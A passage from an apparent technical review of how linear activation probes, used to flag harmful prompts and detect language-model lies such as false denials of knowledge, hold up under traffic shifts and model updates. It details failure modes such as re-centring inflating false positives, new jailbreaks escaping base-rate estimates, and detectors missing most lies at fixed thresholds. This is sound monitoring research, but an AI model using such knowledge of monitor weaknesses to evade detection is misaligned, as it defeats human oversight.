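More traffic would reduce that error but not the error in f. If harmless deployment prompts actually trigger the probe 1.1% of the time, the formula gives a base rate of 0.12%, which is 12 times the true rate. If they trigger it 0.9% of the time, the estimate is negative. Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 10,000 harmless examples, and they have to resemble the deployment traffic.

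Base-rate correction also assumes that harmful prompts look the same as before. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) explains that unlabelled data is generally enough to correct for a change in class proportions, but not to identify a change within the classes unless further constraints apply. A new kind of jailbreak changes what the harmful class contains. If the probe gives these attacks low scores, the estimated base rate will stay flat as the number of attacks rises.

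This correction matters when the probe's output has to be a real probability, for instance when a developer flags every prompt whose expected harm exceeds the cost of reviewing it. A developer who sets the threshold by the false-positive rate on harmless prompts doesn't need it.

### Re-centring activations

A new prompt format or a new version of the model may move all activations in the same direction. Re-centring tries to undo this by subtracting the average target activation and adding the average source activation. For a linear probe with weights w, source mean m_S and target mean m_T, the new score is

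w · (x − m_T + m_S) + b = w · x + b − w · (m_T − m_S).

Re-centring a linear probe changes every text's score by the same amount, so it is equivalent to moving the probe's threshold, however many dimensions the activations have. Whether this helps depends on why the mean activation changed.

Suppose harmless source prompts score −1 on average and harmful ones +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The source data are balanced, so their mean is 0, and the threshold is set at 0. The probe flags 1 − Φ(2), or 2.3%, of harmless prompts. If an update adds 3 to every score, the probe flags nearly everything. A balanced target sample then has a mean of 3, and subtracting that mean restores the original scores exactly.

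Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so its mean after the update is about 2. Subtracting 2 puts harmless prompts at 0, right on the threshold, and the probe flags half of them. The same happens if there was no update at all, because the mean of harmless traffic is −1 and re-centring moves it to 0. In general, if a share π of the traffic is harmful, harmless prompts end up with a mean of −2π, and the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(4π):

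| Harmful share of the traffic used for centring | False-positive rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.01% | 50% |

AUROC is 0.998 in every row. Re-centring has mistaken a change in the mix of classes for a movement of the activations.

Some probes also divide each activation by its standard deviation, and re-estimating the standard deviation on harmless traffic causes a related error. The standard deviation is 1.12 in the balanced source data, partly because the two classes are far apart, but 0.5 for harmless prompts alone. Rescaling harmless traffic to match the source data would more than double its spread. On real models, Shire and Kim found that re-estimating both the mean and the standard deviation on traffic with 1% harmful prompts raised the false-positive rate to 5–24 times its target.

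A developer can fix this by storing harmless prompts, measuring their mean before and after the update, and subtracting only the difference. In the example, this difference is 3, whatever the traffic contains. The developer needs to know that the stored prompts are harmless, but doesn't need labels for any new ones.

### Realignment after a model update

Model updates are the best case for adapting a probe without labels, because the developer can run the same text through the old and new models. The old model's activations are what the probe would have received before the update.

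In June 2026, Duan tested how often updates damage probes and whether such pairs of activations can repair them. The experiment covered Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, four detection tasks, six layers and 12 updates. Some updates stored the weights at lower precision, which reduced AUROC by a median of only 0.002 to 0.006. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small matrices added to the model's weights. These reduced AUROC by a median of about 0.04, whether the developer kept the added matrices separate or merged them into the model. Fine-tuning a model whose weights were already at lower precision reduced AUROC the most, by a median of 0.057.

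The task mattered as much as the update. Duan counted how often a probe lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, and then tried to repair probes in a further 54 cases for each task:

| What the probe detects | Lost at least 0.05 | Cases that needed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information in a prompt | 57% | 51 of 54 |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 27 of 54 |
| High-stakes prompts | 21% | 24 of 54 |
| Unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them | 8% | 9 of 54 |

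Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, such as the presence of a particular number, and that fine-tuning can easily displace the small features that represent it. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to treat personal information differently, so it may have changed the features that the personal-information probes read.

These patterns are regular enough to predict. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC an old probe would lose on an updated model, using facts available before testing, such as the type of update and the probe's geometry. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72 for types of update absent from the predictor's training data, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. A developer could use the predictions to decide which probes to check first.

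To repair a probe, Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a map A that turns each new activation x′ into an approximation of the old activation x. One way to do this is to minimise

Σᵢ |A x′ᵢ − xᵢ|².

The old probe then scores A x′, with its weights unchanged. Every probe at a given layer uses the same map. The prompts used to fit the map differed from those used to test the probes.

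The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a repair as successful if AUROC rose above 0.70 or recovered at least half of its loss. This is a lenient standard, but many results were much better. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on the correspondence between the two models.

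Realignment preserves the old probe's mistakes. If the probe missed attacks in Amharic before the model was updated, it would still miss them afterward, even with a perfect map between the old and new models' activations. Realignment therefore corrects for changes to the model but not for changes in traffic.

Restoring a probe's AUROC also does not necessarily restore its false-positive rate, which Duan did not use to judge the repairs. A map fitted with a penalty on large weights tends to pull activations towards their average. In the earlier example with mean scores of 0 and 3 and a threshold of 2.33, a map that multiplies every score by 0.8 leaves AUROC unchanged but lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2% and the share of harmful prompts caught from 75% to 53%. In practice, penalised maps left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 of Shire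 and Kim's test units. After realigning a probe, a developer should therefore check the threshold on stored harmless prompts.

### Persona coordinates

When the target data are unknown, a developer can try to build a probe direction that doesn't depend on a particular dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (May 2026) did this with role-play. They start from the idea that a language model represents what kind of character would produce a text. If the model represents deceptive characters consistently, the same direction might appear whenever it deceives.

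They wrote prompts for eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. The model answered ten questions as each character, under two versions of the instructions. Most of the questions concern what to disclose at work, for example whether to mention a serious risk that a favourable summary leaves out. Averaging the activations over all of a character's answers gives one vector v_p for that character. The persona direction is the difference between the two group means:

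d = mean of v_p over deceptive characters − mean of v_p over honest characters.

A new response's score is d · x̄, where x̄ is the response's average activation. This requires no labelled lies, but the researchers have to choose characters that represent the right behaviour.

The same vectors can also define the inputs to an ordinary probe. Mahadik and Skapars found the three principal components along which the characters differed most, reduced every activation to its position along those three, and trained a probe on these positions using a labelled dataset. Such a probe has three weights instead of thousands, so it can't use a surface cue that lies outside these components. The components are chosen without target labels, as were those that a language-model judge selected for Yoo and Skapars.

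On Llama-3.2-3B, the coordinates improved transfer between most pairs of deception datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes did badly. They sometimes reduced performance when training and test data came from the same dataset. Sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but badly between them. The coordinates also improved transfer between the groups. Mahadik and Skapars saw broadly similar results on Llama-3-8B, but they tested only these two small models and a limited set of characters.

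### Persona directions on larger models

In November 2026, Al Zami and colleagues tested the method on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using Liars' Bench. On Llama-3.3-70B, the original persona direction reversed on false denials of hazardous knowledge at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.148. At layer 40, the middle of the model, its AUROC was 0.593.

The original deceptive characters lie by controlling what they disclose, and none of them pretends not to know something. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten characters: four who know an answer but deny it, three who honestly don't know, and three who know and say so. This raised the score on false denials at layer 40 to 0.912. It also raised the average over each model's datasets:

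| Model | Original characters | With ten more characters | Liars' Bench probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.682 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.679 | 0.900 | 0.527 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.719 | 0.762 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.380 | 0.441 | 0.530 |

Part of the advantage over the benchmark's probe comes from the choice of layer. A probe trained on the same instruction pairs but at the middle layer averaged 0.778 on Llama and did about as well as the persona direction on Mistral. Adding characters may also help for reasons unrelated to denials. When the researchers added random characters to a random starting set, about one in six additions raised the average on Llama by as much as their own addition had.

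The failure on Qwen remains unexplained. At first the model stayed fully in character in only 28% of its answers, which seemed a likely cause. Changing the prompts raised this to 69%, but the direction still transferred worse than ordinary probes.

The improvement on false denials depended on wording. A direction built only from the ten new characters flagged 88% of false denials, but it also flagged 95% of honest denials and almost none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials whether or not they were honest. About 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926 on this dataset, which is higher than the improved persona direction.

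### The knowledge direction

A false denial of knowledge differs from an honest one in what the model knows. Al Zami and colleagues tried to find a direction for this difference without using any lies that a model had told. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. After each question they inserted a denial of knowledge, using the same two wordings throughout, and recorded the activations. The knowledge direction is the average activation after answerable questions minus the average after unanswerable ones. The replies are the same in both groups, so the wording of the denial cannot produce the difference.

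They then tested this direction on lies and honest denials with the same wording. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed:

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

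The knowledge direction beats random directions on Llama and Mistral, but only barely on Qwen. The Gemma test has only 34 lies and shares only an opening sentence, so it is too small to be conclusive. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.779, about the same as the knowledge direction, so building the direction without labelled lies gave no clear improvement.

The questions still differ when the reply is held constant. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect topic or style. The honest denials in Liars' Bench also concern questions that have answers the model does not know, not questions nobody can answer.

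Outside this controlled comparison, the knowledge direction is less reliable. It scored 0.865 on all of Llama's false denials and honest answers, but removing the part that responds to the words of a denial reduced this to 0.349. On the gender-secret models from Liars' Bench, where lies and honest answers are both denials, it scored 0.861 for the Llama version, slightly above the random limit of 0.824, but only 0.440 for the Mistral version.

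Al Zami and colleagues also summed the persona and knowledge scores. In an outside lie-detection contest, the sum averaged 0.657 over eight datasets, compared with 0.705 for the persona direction alone and 0.784 for a probe trained on instruction pairs. The contest included new models and new lies, so it is a better guide to unfamiliar deployments than the dataset that inspired the extra characters.

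Again, detectors that ranked answers well missed most of the lies once the researchers set a threshold. They chose each threshold to flag 1% of a dataset's own honest answers. This test is easier than deployment because it uses labelled honest answers from the target dataset. Still, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any model, averaged over that model's datasets. On Llama, the persona direction caught 47%, the combination 38%, the instruction-pair probe 32% and the knowledge direction 21%.
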